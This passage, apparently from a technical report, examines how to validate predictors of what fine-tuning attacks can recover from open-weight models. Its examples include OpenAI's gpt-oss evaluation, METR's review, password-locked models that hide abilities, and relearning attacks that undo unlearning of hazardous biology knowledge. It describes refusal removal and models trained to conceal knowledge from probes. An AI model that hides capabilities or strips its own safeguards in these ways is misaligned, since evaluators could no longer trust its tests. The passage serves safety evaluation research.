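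Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not get "quick wins" this way. They compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models performed about equally well on both biology tests and general tests. The team reasons that if halving the biology data did not visibly hurt performance, restoring some of it may not help much.

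Nobody tested this by continuing the pre-training of gpt-oss. The two models may differ in many other ways that affect their biology scores. An attacker could also concentrate on specialist material for a particular task instead of restoring the general mix of biology texts that OpenAI had reduced. The paper notes in its list of limitations that restoring the filtered documents might add to what reinforcement fine-tuning achieved.

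*Deep Ignorance* shows that this kind of attack is feasible at small scale, since its largest attack took only about 34 GPU-hours. A similar run on gpt-oss, a much larger model, would have cost more, but a seven-figure budget could probably have covered it. Until someone tries it, the study's result is best read as the most that OpenAI achieved with reinforcement fine-tuning and a few alternatives.

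### What METR could and could not see

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to review the attack method. One of them was METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain.

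METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. The table shows five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities as done, but only two of the six on additional tests.

Some of METR's advice made the attack stronger. o3 had already passed the expert level on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought that ProtocolQA might determine whether OpenAI would classify a model as "High", and recommended training on material closer to it and checking the test itself. OpenAI added procedures with errors inserted by o3 to the training data. It also reran every model on a corrected version of the test, because the old one had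 overstated their performance.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. It replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

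This makes the attack harder to interpret. If the attacked model was 20 points below the threshold, the attack could have fallen well short of the worst case without affecting the decision, but if it was two points below, better settings might have changed the decision. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Judging a predictor would require the same information, since an error counts as a missed danger only if the true result is above the threshold.

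METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions didn't change. The review gave OpenAI's attack more outside scrutiny than most developers' tests receive. But OpenAI designed and ran the attack itself, so the review can't replace an attack by an independent team.

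### Abilities hidden on purpose

One way to find out how much an attack misses is to test it on models whose hidden ability the researchers already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt and colleagues, creates such models by training them on two sets of answers to the same kind of problem. The model learns to give answers from a strong source when the prompt contains a password, and from a weak source when the password is missing or wrong. In the training examples with weak answers, 20% of the prompts had no password and 80% had a wrong one, so that the model would respond only to the right one.

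Anyone who doesn't know the password sees a weak model. The researchers can enter it and measure what the model can really do, then have an attacker fine-tune the locked model without it. If the locked model scores L, the unlocked model U and the attacked model A, the share of the hidden ability that the attack recovered is

(A − L) / (U − L).

If, for example, a model scores 10 when locked, 60 when unlocked with the password and 50 after the attack, the attacker has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. The attack shortfall is at least 10 points, and could be larger because the best attack might also teach the model things it couldn't do even with the password.

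This calculation can't be done for unlearned models, because when an attack fails, the attack may have been weak or the knowledge may be gone. A locked model certainly still has the ability.

Fine-tuning appears to be good at bringing out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that fine-tuning and other changes to a model can effectively draw out harmful behaviour and capabilities, even when the released model seems relatively safe. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the choice of password made very little difference to how well the models performed, either once locked or after the researchers had tried to recover the ability.

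An ability planted this way is probably easier to recover than one that a model has only partly learned. The locked model can already do the whole task, so fine-tuning only has to overturn a rule about when to do it, much as in refusal removal. A model that was trained on a lot of relevant science but never practised applying it has only part of the skill, and the attacker needs better data and more training to build the rest. A high recovery rate on locked models therefore doesn't show that an attack would bring out most of the dangerous ability in an ordinary released model.

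A low rate is more informative, because an attack that can't recover an ability known to be present is too weak to serve as ground truth. Researchers could include a few locked models in a validation study without telling the attackers which they are. If the attackers recovered only half of the hidden ability, the researchers would have good reason to improve the attack before using its results to judge a predictor.

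## Measuring how accurate a predictor is

After the attacks, a validation study has two numbers for each model, the predicted result P and the attack's actual result A. Researchers can measure how well P and A agree in four ways, and a predictor can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures

Ranking concerns only the order of the models. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. They rank the n models once by P and once by A, and take the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

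ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Among the six invented models A to F, only E and F swap places, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

The mean absolute error measures how far off the predictions are:

mean absolute error = (sum of |P − A|) / n.

The errors for the six models are 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 40, and their average is 8.5. The average makes it hard to see the error of 40, which is the one that matters, and it treats predictions that are too high the same as predictions that are too low. Researchers can compute it only if P and A are on the same scale. A raw score such as FRAG is not on the same scale as A, so researchers first have to use some of the attacked models to fit a formula that converts scores into expected attack results, and then test the formula on the other models.

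P and A should describe a model's level after the attack, because developers compare that level with a danger line. Predicting the gain shows whether a score adds information beyond the starting level, but a gain can mislead on its own. In Chen and colleagues' published list, one three-billion-parameter model gained 0.275 and ended at 0.494, while another gained 0.339 but ended at 0.396. Xiao and colleagues also found gains hard to interpret when models start from different levels, so they compared models that started from nearly the same level.

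Some predictors might state a probability that an attack at the given budget will make the model dangerous. Calibration then means that, among models given a probability of 5%, about 5% turn out dangerous. Researchers check this with a reliability table, which groups the models by stated probability. Here is one for 100 invented models:

| Stated probability | Models | Dangerous after the attack | Actual share |
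|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The Brier score condenses such a table into one number. If r is the stated probability, and o is 1 for a model that became dangerous and 0 for any other,

Brier score = (sum of (r − o)²) / n.

A perfect Brier score is zero. The predictions in the table score 0.167, which is better than the 0.206 from assigning every model the overall rate of 29%. But the predictor is wrong by a factor of three in the top row, which contains the models that a developer would release. Correcting the prediction in that row to 15% would improve the score only to 0.161, so a study should publish the table as well as the score.

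One-sided coverage applies when the predictor comes with a ceiling, U, that the attack result should not exceed:

coverage = (number of models with A ≤ U) / n.

If a developer sets the ceiling five points above each score for A to F, the ceiling holds for five of the six models, a coverage of 83%. A ceiling of 100 for every model would give full coverage but no information. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a prediction of 0.7 plus or minus 100. A study should therefore also report how many models have a ceiling below the danger line.

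A release decision depends mainly on one-sided coverage, because the developer needs to know whether an attacker could push a particular model past the danger threshold. The model's rank among other models isn't enough to determine that. Ranking is useful for choosing which of many models to attack first. Calibrated probabilities help a developer weigh the consequences of missing a danger against those of a false alarm.

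A predictor can correlate strongly with an attack's outcome or put an upper bound on it, and neither property guarantees the other. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) presents both for the same score. The score correlated strongly with the knowledge recovered after relearning in Llama-3 models of three sizes, and a separate theorem puts an upper bound on recovery. According to the paper, the theorem neither implies the correlation nor depends on it.

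### A perfect ranking with every value wrong

Suppose a predictor estimates that four models will score 10, 20, 30 and 40 points after fine-tuning attacks, and they actually score 55, 65, 75 and 85. It ranks the models correctly, so ρ is 1, but every prediction is 45 points too low. If scores above 60 count as dangerous, a developer relying on these predictions would release all four models, three of which are dangerous.

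*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) shows that a measure of order can miss a shift of this kind in real models. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by a model's internal signals, then applied the same probe after a fine-tuning attack. They measured how often the probe scored a harmful request above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the attacked Llama models, this figure stayed between 0.892 and 0.997. But the attack had shifted the scores, and the further they moved, the less accurate the probe's original cut-off became (rank correlation −0.80).

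Fixing such an error requires only accurate attack results. In the example of the four models, adding 45 to every prediction makes them all exact.

### When every test attack falls ten points short

Suppose a team attacks five models, and each attack falls ten points short of what the best attacker with the same budget could achieve. The team then fits a predictor to its results.

| Model | Prediction | Test attack | True worst case |
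|---|---|---|---|
| J | 26 | 25 | 35 |
| K | 37 | 38 | 48 |
| L | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| M | 53 | 54 | 64 |
| N | 63 | 62 | 72 |

The predictor closely matches the test attacks but underestimates the true worst case for every model. Against the test attacks, its rank correlation is 1, its mean absolute error is 1 point, and a ceiling two points above each prediction holds for all five models. Against the true worst case, its mean absolute error is 9.8 points and the same ceiling fails for every model. Model M is a missed danger because the developer would see a prediction of 53 and a test result of 54, while a better attacker could reach 64.

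The team can't detect this from the correlation. If A = W − 10 for every model, the models rank in the same order on A as on W, so ρ is the same whichever one the team uses. The mean absolute error and the coverage change, but only someone who knows W could compute the correct values.

The one-pass and ten-pass attacks by Chen and colleagues show how large such a shortfall can be. Their three methods ranked in the same order in both attacks, so a predictor that matched the one-pass results exactly would have a perfect rank correlation with the ten-pass results. Its predictions would still be too low by an average of 0.62, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

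How far a test attack falls short of the strongest attack also differs between models, which can change their ranking. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the success of relearning depended heavily on the format of the attacker's data, even when the information was the same. A team that uses one dataset for every model may therefore fall further short on some models than on others. A predictor fitted to those results could reflect how well the dataset suits each model rather than how well the model resists attack.

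The team could estimate how far its attacks fall short of bringing out a model's full ability. It could attack a few models again with a much larger budget and see how far the results rise, or include password-locked models, whose hidden ability it already knows. Either check gives only a minimum for the shortfall, but adding that minimum to every ceiling is better than assuming the shortfall is zero. Attacking more models in the same way would not help measure the shortfall.

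### What a correlation from 30 models is worth

Even with perfect attacks, a correlation from a small set of models is uncertain. A standard method for finding a 95% interval converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two ends back. For FRAG's reported −0.78 on 30 models, ignoring the sign, z is 1.045 and the margin is 0.377, so the interval runs from about −0.89 to −0.58. The correlation computed from the published list is about −0.60, and its interval runs from −0.79 to −0.31.

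With fewer models, the interval quickly becomes too wide to be useful. For the 11 models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the correlation of 0.65 has an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.90. Excluding the three models that unlearning had broken raises the correlation slightly to 0.68, but the interval for the remaining eight includes zero.

These intervals assume that the models are independent, but the 30 models in the FRAG study are not. Chen and colleagues made them from two original models with five unlearning methods, using the same random seed throughout. Models made with the same method behave alike. All six RMU models gained between 0.625 and 0.776 under attack, while all six made with Chen and colleagues' own method gained 0.105 or less. Differences between methods account for about 85% of the variation in the gains, so a sixth RMU model adds little information beyond the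 first five.

The other extreme is to count each method as one case. With five methods, a correlation of −0.78 has an interval from −0.98 to +0.33. The 30 models provide as much evidence as between five and 30 separate cases would, probably closer to five.

Researchers can check how much a correlation depends on a few models by leaving some out. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) correlated eight scores meant to detect suppressed knowledge with the success of four kinds of attack, then recalculated each correlation with one model missing at a time. It used 26 or 27 models that had passed a check of the unlearning. The correlations were both stable and mostly statistically significant for only one kind of attack, which puts examples in the prompt, so the paper limits its claim to that attack. Where models come in families, as in the FRAG study, researchers should leave out a whole family at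 a time, because removing one model would leave similar ones in the data.

Another remedy is to calculate the correlation within each family. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for J-Access, a score that measures how often a forgotten name is still readable in a model's middle layers when the model doesn't output it. They scored 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods and attacked a selection of them. The rank correlation between J-Access and the amount of knowledge recovered was 0.35 across all the attacked models and 0.45 within methods. Differences between methods therefore can't explain J-Access's success, whereas they explain most of FRAG's. But the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which is the group from which a developer would choose a model to release.

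### Comparison with a trivial predictor

A predictor's correlation means little until researchers compare it with that of a much simpler rule. Model size is an obvious candidate, since larger models usually know more. In the FRAG study, model size had a correlation of only 0.16 with the gain, partly because there were just two sizes.

A better trivial rule is to check whether the unlearning method pruned the model. In the published list, pruning has a rank correlation of −0.64 with the gain, which is weaker than the −0.78 reported for FRAG but slightly stronger than the −0.60 recalculated from the list. If −0.60 is right, a developer would have ranked the models at least as well by knowing which ones were pruned as by using FRAG.

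The name of the method is even more informative. Predicting each model's gain as the average gain of the other five models made with the same method gives a mean absolute error of 0.08, compared with 0.20 when using the average of all 29 other models. A formula that converts FRAG scores into gains would need an error below 0.08 to be worth using on these methods, although it could still help with a new method that nobody has attacked.

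Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted how often prompt attacks succeed against 79 models, using each model's replies to a small number of prompts. In each of 200 random splits, they fitted the predictor on 50 models and measured its mean absolute error on the other 29. They compared it with two trivial rules: predicting the average success rate across the 50 models, or the average across those from the same company as the model being tested. A version that combined the replies with their similarity to other models' replies had a lower error than both rules once it had five prompts. Nobody has published a comparable test for fine-tuning attacks on so many models from different developers.

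Comparing a score with a trivial rule can also show that the score adds nothing to what the developer already knows. Song and colleagues used J-Access to predict which individual facts a model would recover. It scored 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding it to ordinary measures of the model's answers improved the prediction by 0.0002.

### Tests on the author's own method

Researchers who invent a score often invent a defence based on the same idea, and include the defended models when they test the score. The defence may work for some other reason, such as pruning more weights. Its models would then have high scores and low recovery, which would strengthen the correlation even if the score did not predict recovery in anyone else's models.

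Chen and colleagues were right to leave those models out as a precaution. But the recalculated correlation for the remaining 24 models is about −0.3, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.12 even if one treats the models as independent. Judging by that figure, most of the evidence for FRAG comes from Chen and colleagues' own method.

Even after researchers exclude their own models, the test can still be circular if they chose the formula, the layers or the attack settings for giving good results on the remaining models. They can avoid this by fixing the score and the attack on one set of models and reporting accuracy on another, preferably made by other people. Song and colleagues used public models from an existing collection and fixed the attack rules in advance.

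They also tested models trained to get a good score. As they increased the penalty for a high J-Access score during unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten items that a relearning attack recovered rose from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the knowledge from the test, so a lower score accompanied greater recovery. Accuracy measured on ordinary models therefore doesn't apply to models trained to optimise the same score.

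### Noise in the attack results

If a repeat of the same attack can give a different result, even a perfect predictor will disagree with the ground truth. Suppose the models' true results have a standard deviation of T points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of E points to each attack. The highest correlation that a perfect predictor can expect is then about

√(T² / (T² + E²)).

With T = 10 and E = 4, this limit is 0.93. If the models are so similar that T is only 3, it drops to 0.60, and a study could reject an excellent predictor. In that case, averaging four runs per model halves E and raises the limit to 0.83. Even a perfect predictor would appear to have a mean absolute error of about 3.2 points if each single run had an error of 4 points.

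*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives an idea of how large such noise can be. It tested an existing unlearning method with and without a new addition, using three random seeds and the same 64-step relearning attack. The addition lowered the recovery score by 0.101 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.032 between seeds. A difference that large is clear in a single comparison, but if two models truly differed by only 0.03, a single comparison with the same noise would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six.

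A study can average repeated runs and still follow the rule that the strongest attack counts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) ran each relearning attack at three step sizes and recorded the highest recovery during training. It repeated each attack three times and reported the mean. Because the study looked for the maximum within each attack, the repeats show how much that maximum varies. Publishing this variation lets readers judge whether a predictor's errors are larger than chance alone would produce.

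### No missed dangers so far

A study may find that the predictor missed nothing. This is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the predictor misses a share p of models, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent models is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

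The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 models the rule gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. With 300 models both give about 1%.

Medical researchers use the rule when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend the exact formula for small groups and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad reaction. They also cite an earlier warning that people can become unreasonably optimistic when a small test of a diagnostic method misses no cases.

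The number n must count only the cases in which the predictor could have missed a danger. If a study attacks 30 models and three become dangerous, n is 3. Even if the predictor catches all three, the upper limit on the share of dangerous models it misses is 63%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 independent dangerous models and no misses. Nine versions of one model would count as far fewer than nine independent models.

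*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Using a weak attack in a validation study is like looking carelessly. In the example of models J to N, a study that used the weak attack would have recorded no missed danger, because the only model the attack pushed past 60 was the one the predictor flagged. The rule of three allows for bad luck in the choice of models, but not for an attack shortfall.

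### Ceilings from earlier errors

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a predictor's past errors into a ceiling with a known chance of holding. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. For fine-tuning attacks, it would take four steps:

1. Attack n models that played no part in building the predictor.
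2. For each one, calculate how far the result exceeded the prediction, A − P.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort these errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add that error to the prediction for a new model to get its ceiling.

The method needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the predictor. If the new model is drawn from the same source as the n earlier models, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the errors are ranked. A ceiling based on the largest earlier error fails only if the new error is larger still, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1).

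This sets the minimum number of models. For a miss rate of 5%, 1/(n + 1) must be no more than 1/20, so n must be at least 19. For 1%, n must be at least 99. With fewer models, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and only an infinite ceiling provides the required guarantee.

A poor predictor's ceiling is still valid, but it is high. Among the six models A to F, the largest error is 40 points, for F. A ceiling 40 points above the score would hold for a new model with a probability of at least 6/7, or 86%. With a danger line at 60, the developer could release only models that score below 20. If the study had happened not to include F, the largest error would have been 3 points, and a ceiling 3 points above the score would have held with a probability of at least 5/6, or 83%. The developer could then have released any model that scored below 57, including one like F.

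The two guarantees are almost the same, even though the ceilings differ by 37 points, because each guarantee is an average over all the sets of models a study might have drawn. A developer has only one set and will reuse its ceiling. With 19 models and a target miss rate of 5%, there is a 13.5% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) observed this effect with images of human tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They aimed for 90% coverage and set up the method many times, using ten images each time. Actual coverage was below 85% in 19% of these attempts, and the problem disappeared only with about 200 images.

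A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular ceiling fails for no more than 5% of models needs 59 models instead of 19, or 299 instead of 99 for no more than 1%. The figures of 59 and 299 come from the same equation as the rule of three, because no earlier model has exceeded a ceiling set at the largest earlier error. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues offer a version of the method with this stronger kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, far more than anyone could afford to test with full fine-tuning attacks.

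Coverage can also be high overall but poor for dangerous models. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population split 90% to 10% between two groups. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one has 90% coverage. Similarly, if one model in 20 is dangerous, a ceiling could hold for 95% of models and fail for every dangerous one. Researchers can calculate a separate ceiling for each group, but each group then needs its own 19 or 99 models, and those in the dangerous group must be models that an attack has already made dangerous.

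The ceiling applies to the result the same team would get by attacking the next model in the same way. If the team's attacks score ten points lower than a better attacker's would, its ceilings are also ten points too low for that attacker. The guarantee also requires the next model to be similar enough to the earlier ones that it could have been one of them. A ceiling based on nineteen small models from last year has no such guarantee for a much larger model with a new design.

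## Whether accuracy on past models carries over to new ones

A developer uses a predictor on a model that didn't exist when researchers validated it. The new model may belong to a different family (a group of models that share an original model or a developer's training methods). It may also be larger than any model in the study, and attackers may have found new methods since. A predictor can stay accurate under one of these changes and fail under another, so researchers have to test each change separately.

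### What to hold out

To test whether accuracy carries over, researchers hold out part of their data while they build the predictor, and use that part only to check the finished version. The choice of held-out data determines what the test can show.

| Carry-over to | Results to hold out | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| new attacks | all results from one kind of attack | a near-copy of that attack among the rest |
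| new model families | all models from one family | a descendant of that family under another name |
| larger models | all models above a chosen size | choosing the formula after seeing results for large models |

When a study holds out an attack to test a predictor, it is easy to overlook near-copies of that attack left in the data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimated models' missing test scores from their scores on other tests, and a test's scores were easier to predict if a strongly correlated test stayed in the data. Similarly, holding out a 16-step attack but keeping a 20-step version provides little evidence about accuracy on new attacks.

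To test whether accuracy carries over to new model families, researchers can leave out one developer at a time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) did this with 34 models from ten companies. It fitted the relation between coding and science scores on nine companies' models, then measured the prediction error on the tenth company's models.

Whether a predictor stays accurate on larger models is the hardest to test, because the test requires full attacks on large models, and gpt-oss is almost the only large model with published results. A study of models with one to eight billion parameters can hold out the largest for testing, but accurate predictions for it are weak evidence that the predictor will work on a model with 120 billion.

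### 65 versions of one Llama model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether results from one attack carry over to others. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight copies of the model at different stages of training with each method. They also included a published model protected by TAR, for a total of 65 models.

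The researchers ran 11 attacks on each model and recorded how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six changed the model itself. Two of these altered its internal signals, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack trained the model on encyclopedia articles. The other two trained it on biology papers, one with low-rank fine-tuning and the other with full fine-tuning.

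This gives 11 numbers per model. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of these numbers that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, so the results of a few attacks contain a lot of information about the rest.

Most of that overlap is among the prompt attacks, whose results correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks were less alike, and the most important combination separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from everything else. The results of the attacks that matter most for an open-weight model were therefore among the hardest to predict from the other attacks.

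The better of those two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The fine-tuning attacks also took far less computing, with up to 16 forward passes (runs of the model over a batch of text) by the researchers' count, compared with at least 5,120 for one of the prompt attacks. A developer could therefore use a short fine-tuning attack to estimate the most that prompt attacks can achieve.

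The UK AI Security Institute contributed a secret attack to test the ceiling on something most of the team had never seen. Only the authors who worked with the institute had access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the ceiling's failure rate rose from 1.5% to 7.7%. Correlations with the secret attack were also weaker. The ceiling may fail even more often against future attacks, and it has no statistical guarantee of the kind conformal prediction offers.

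The ceiling can also be far too high. The best model made by circuit breaking scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best tampering attack. The tampering score is a safe estimate of what prompts can do, but it is 38 points higher than the best prompt attack achieved.

These results are about using fine-tuning to predict prompt attacks. A developer about to release weights needs to predict the effect of a large fine-tuning attack from something smaller, which the study doesn't test. Its longest listed attack ran for 50 steps, so the study can't show whether a model that resists 16 steps of fine-tuning also resists 10,000.

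How well prompt attacks work on a model doesn't seem to predict how well fine-tuning attacks work either. Che and colleagues list the best prompt-attack and tampering results for the top model from each of the eight methods. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only eight models.

The paper is better known for showing how quickly fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. According to its summary, 16 steps are enough, although its list of settings includes attacks of 25 and 50 steps. Even a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

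The researchers also tried to predict the worst prompt attack from the results of other attacks, holding out all the models made by one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 if all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 if they included tampering. This is a fair test of whether accuracy carries over to a new unlearning method, but not to a new model family, because every model was derived from the same Llama model. Two of the strongest prompt attacks also had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, so when the researchers held out one attack, one with very similar results usually remained.

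Results carried over less well to a different test of dangerous knowledge than to a different attack. Models' scores on the institute's own biology test had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP scores. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP correlated only weakly with scores on the institute's test. A predictor validated on one set of biology questions may therefore be much less accurate on another.

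There is some encouraging evidence from refusal removal. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that a model tended to forget the same safety examples when the harmful fine-tuning data changed, so one fine-tuning run could be used to estimate what another would erase. But the share of harmful data was the same in these runs, so the attacks were fairly similar.

### The record with ordinary fine-tuning

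Researchers outside AI safety have worked on the same problem for years. Someone with medical scans, for example, may want to know which of many public models will classify the scans best after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning every model. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual approach, which is to compute a score for each model and then check that the scores correlate with accuracy after fine-tuning. This work is useful here because ordinary fine-tuning is harmless and takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

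Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared five such scores in 715,000 test setups. Each setup combined a pool of models, a target dataset for fine-tuning and a measure of how well the scores predicted the results. Many setups reused the same fine-tuning runs. In one part of the study, they fine-tuned 17 models on 16 datasets each and drew nearly 300,000 setups from those 272 runs by taking different subsets of models. A team that has attacked 30 models could likewise recalculate its predictor's accuracy on thousands of subsets of those models with very little extra computing.

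The researchers ranked the five scores from best to worst in each setup, then compared the rankings from setups that differed in only one respect. On a scale where 1 means the ranking never changed and 0 means no agreement, agreement was 0.60 when they changed the pool of models, 0.53 when they changed the measure and 0.23 when they changed the target dataset.

The best predictor also depended on the kind of task. For labelling every pixel of an image, a score called LogME came first in 56% of setups and another, NLEEP, in 4%. For choosing a model design to classify whole photographs, NLEEP came first in 73% and LogME in 17%. In a study of dangerous fine-tuning, the target dataset corresponds to the attacker's data and the dangerous field. If rankings vary as much there, the best predictor for biology could be a poor one for cyber attacks.

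Some of the tests were also too easy. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a standard set of 11 image models that many papers had used. Most came from two families, in several sizes, and the largest usually performed best. They ranked the models in one fixed order for every dataset, mainly from largest to smallest. This ranking averaged 0.91 on a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top models, while the best of six published scores averaged 0.57.

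They designed the list to exploit the same models repeatedly ranking highest, so 0.91 is a generous figure. But when they removed the four larger members of the two families, all the published scores fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. Agostinelli and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a test of predicting which dataset a model would handle best. Counting the categories in each dataset gave a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the best published score. When every dataset had the same number of categories, the best score's correlation was only 0.54.

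Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, found that these problems persist. They tested seven scores on repeated random samples from each of eight medical datasets. On small samples of breast ultrasound images, LogME ranked the same model first or last depending on the sample. The scores agreed poorly with the results of real fine-tuning throughout.

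The results of real fine-tuning were unstable too. One model ranked third, sixth or tenth on the ultrasound images, depending on which images the researchers used for training. Another ranked second or eleventh, depending on how they measured accuracy. On a different dataset, every model scored at least 0.99 out of 1, so the ranking reflected tiny differences, as it does with refusal removal.

### Fifty models of the same size

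Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared models of the same size, so a predictor could not succeed by favouring larger models. They made 50 one-billion-parameter language models by continuing one model's training with different data and training objectives. They fine-tuned all 50 on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from supplied documents and answering them from memory. They then tested whether predictors could identify which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after fine-tuning.

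Low perplexity on general text is a common sign of a good model, and larger models with lower perplexity usually do better after fine-tuning. But among these 50 models, choosing the one with lower perplexity was wrong for 62% to 67% of pairs, depending on the task, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two other indicators did better: perplexity on filling gaps in a text instead of continuing it, and accuracy on questions when the prompt included a few worked examples. The best version of the second was wrong for 23% to 30% of pairs. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on five indicators together. On models it had not seen, it was wrong for 25% to 27% of pairs, less than half the error rate of ordinary perplexity.

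That comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because choosing the model with lower perplexity was worse than guessing. Always choosing the model with higher perplexity would have been wrong for 31% to 37% of the same test pairs. This reversed rule probably works only in this pool. Some of the training objectives teach a model to fill gaps, which may help with later fine-tuning but leave the model worse at continuing ordinary text. Across models of different sizes, the usual rule of choosing lower perplexity holds, so the reversed rule would fail. A developer who learned which rule to use from one set of models could therefore choose the wrong one for the next set.

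The classifier was also least reliable on pairs of models that differed little after fine-tuning. It did little better than guessing on the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, but was right about 90% of the time on the fifth with the largest. It worked nearly as well on a task it had not been trained for, which suggests its accuracy may carry over between tasks. But the researchers split the 50 models at random, so most of the test models had close relatives in the training set, and they left larger models to future work.

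### Why a mix of sizes makes a predictor look good

Suppose a study attacks 30 models, ten each with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and every larger model ends up more dangerous than every smaller one. A score that ranks models by size, and orders those of the same size at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the attack results across all 30 models, but an average of zero among models of the same size.

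The 0.89 correlation would not help a developer choose between five candidate versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. It would also be weak evidence that the predictor could flag a new 8-billion-parameter model that is unusually dangerous for its size. Researchers can show the problem by reporting the correlation separately for each model size. Singh and colleagues recommend going further and comparing only models of similar size, with at most one from each family.

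The effects of model size and family are also easy to confuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned some weights from three models and then fine-tuned the models on harmless text, which normally weakens refusals. Harmfulness was lower than in the unpruned versions by 88% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 59% in a Qwen model with 14 billion and 32% in a Qwen model with 32 billion. The smaller reduction in the larger Qwen model suggests that pruning becomes less effective as size increases. The difference between the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model could come from either size or family.

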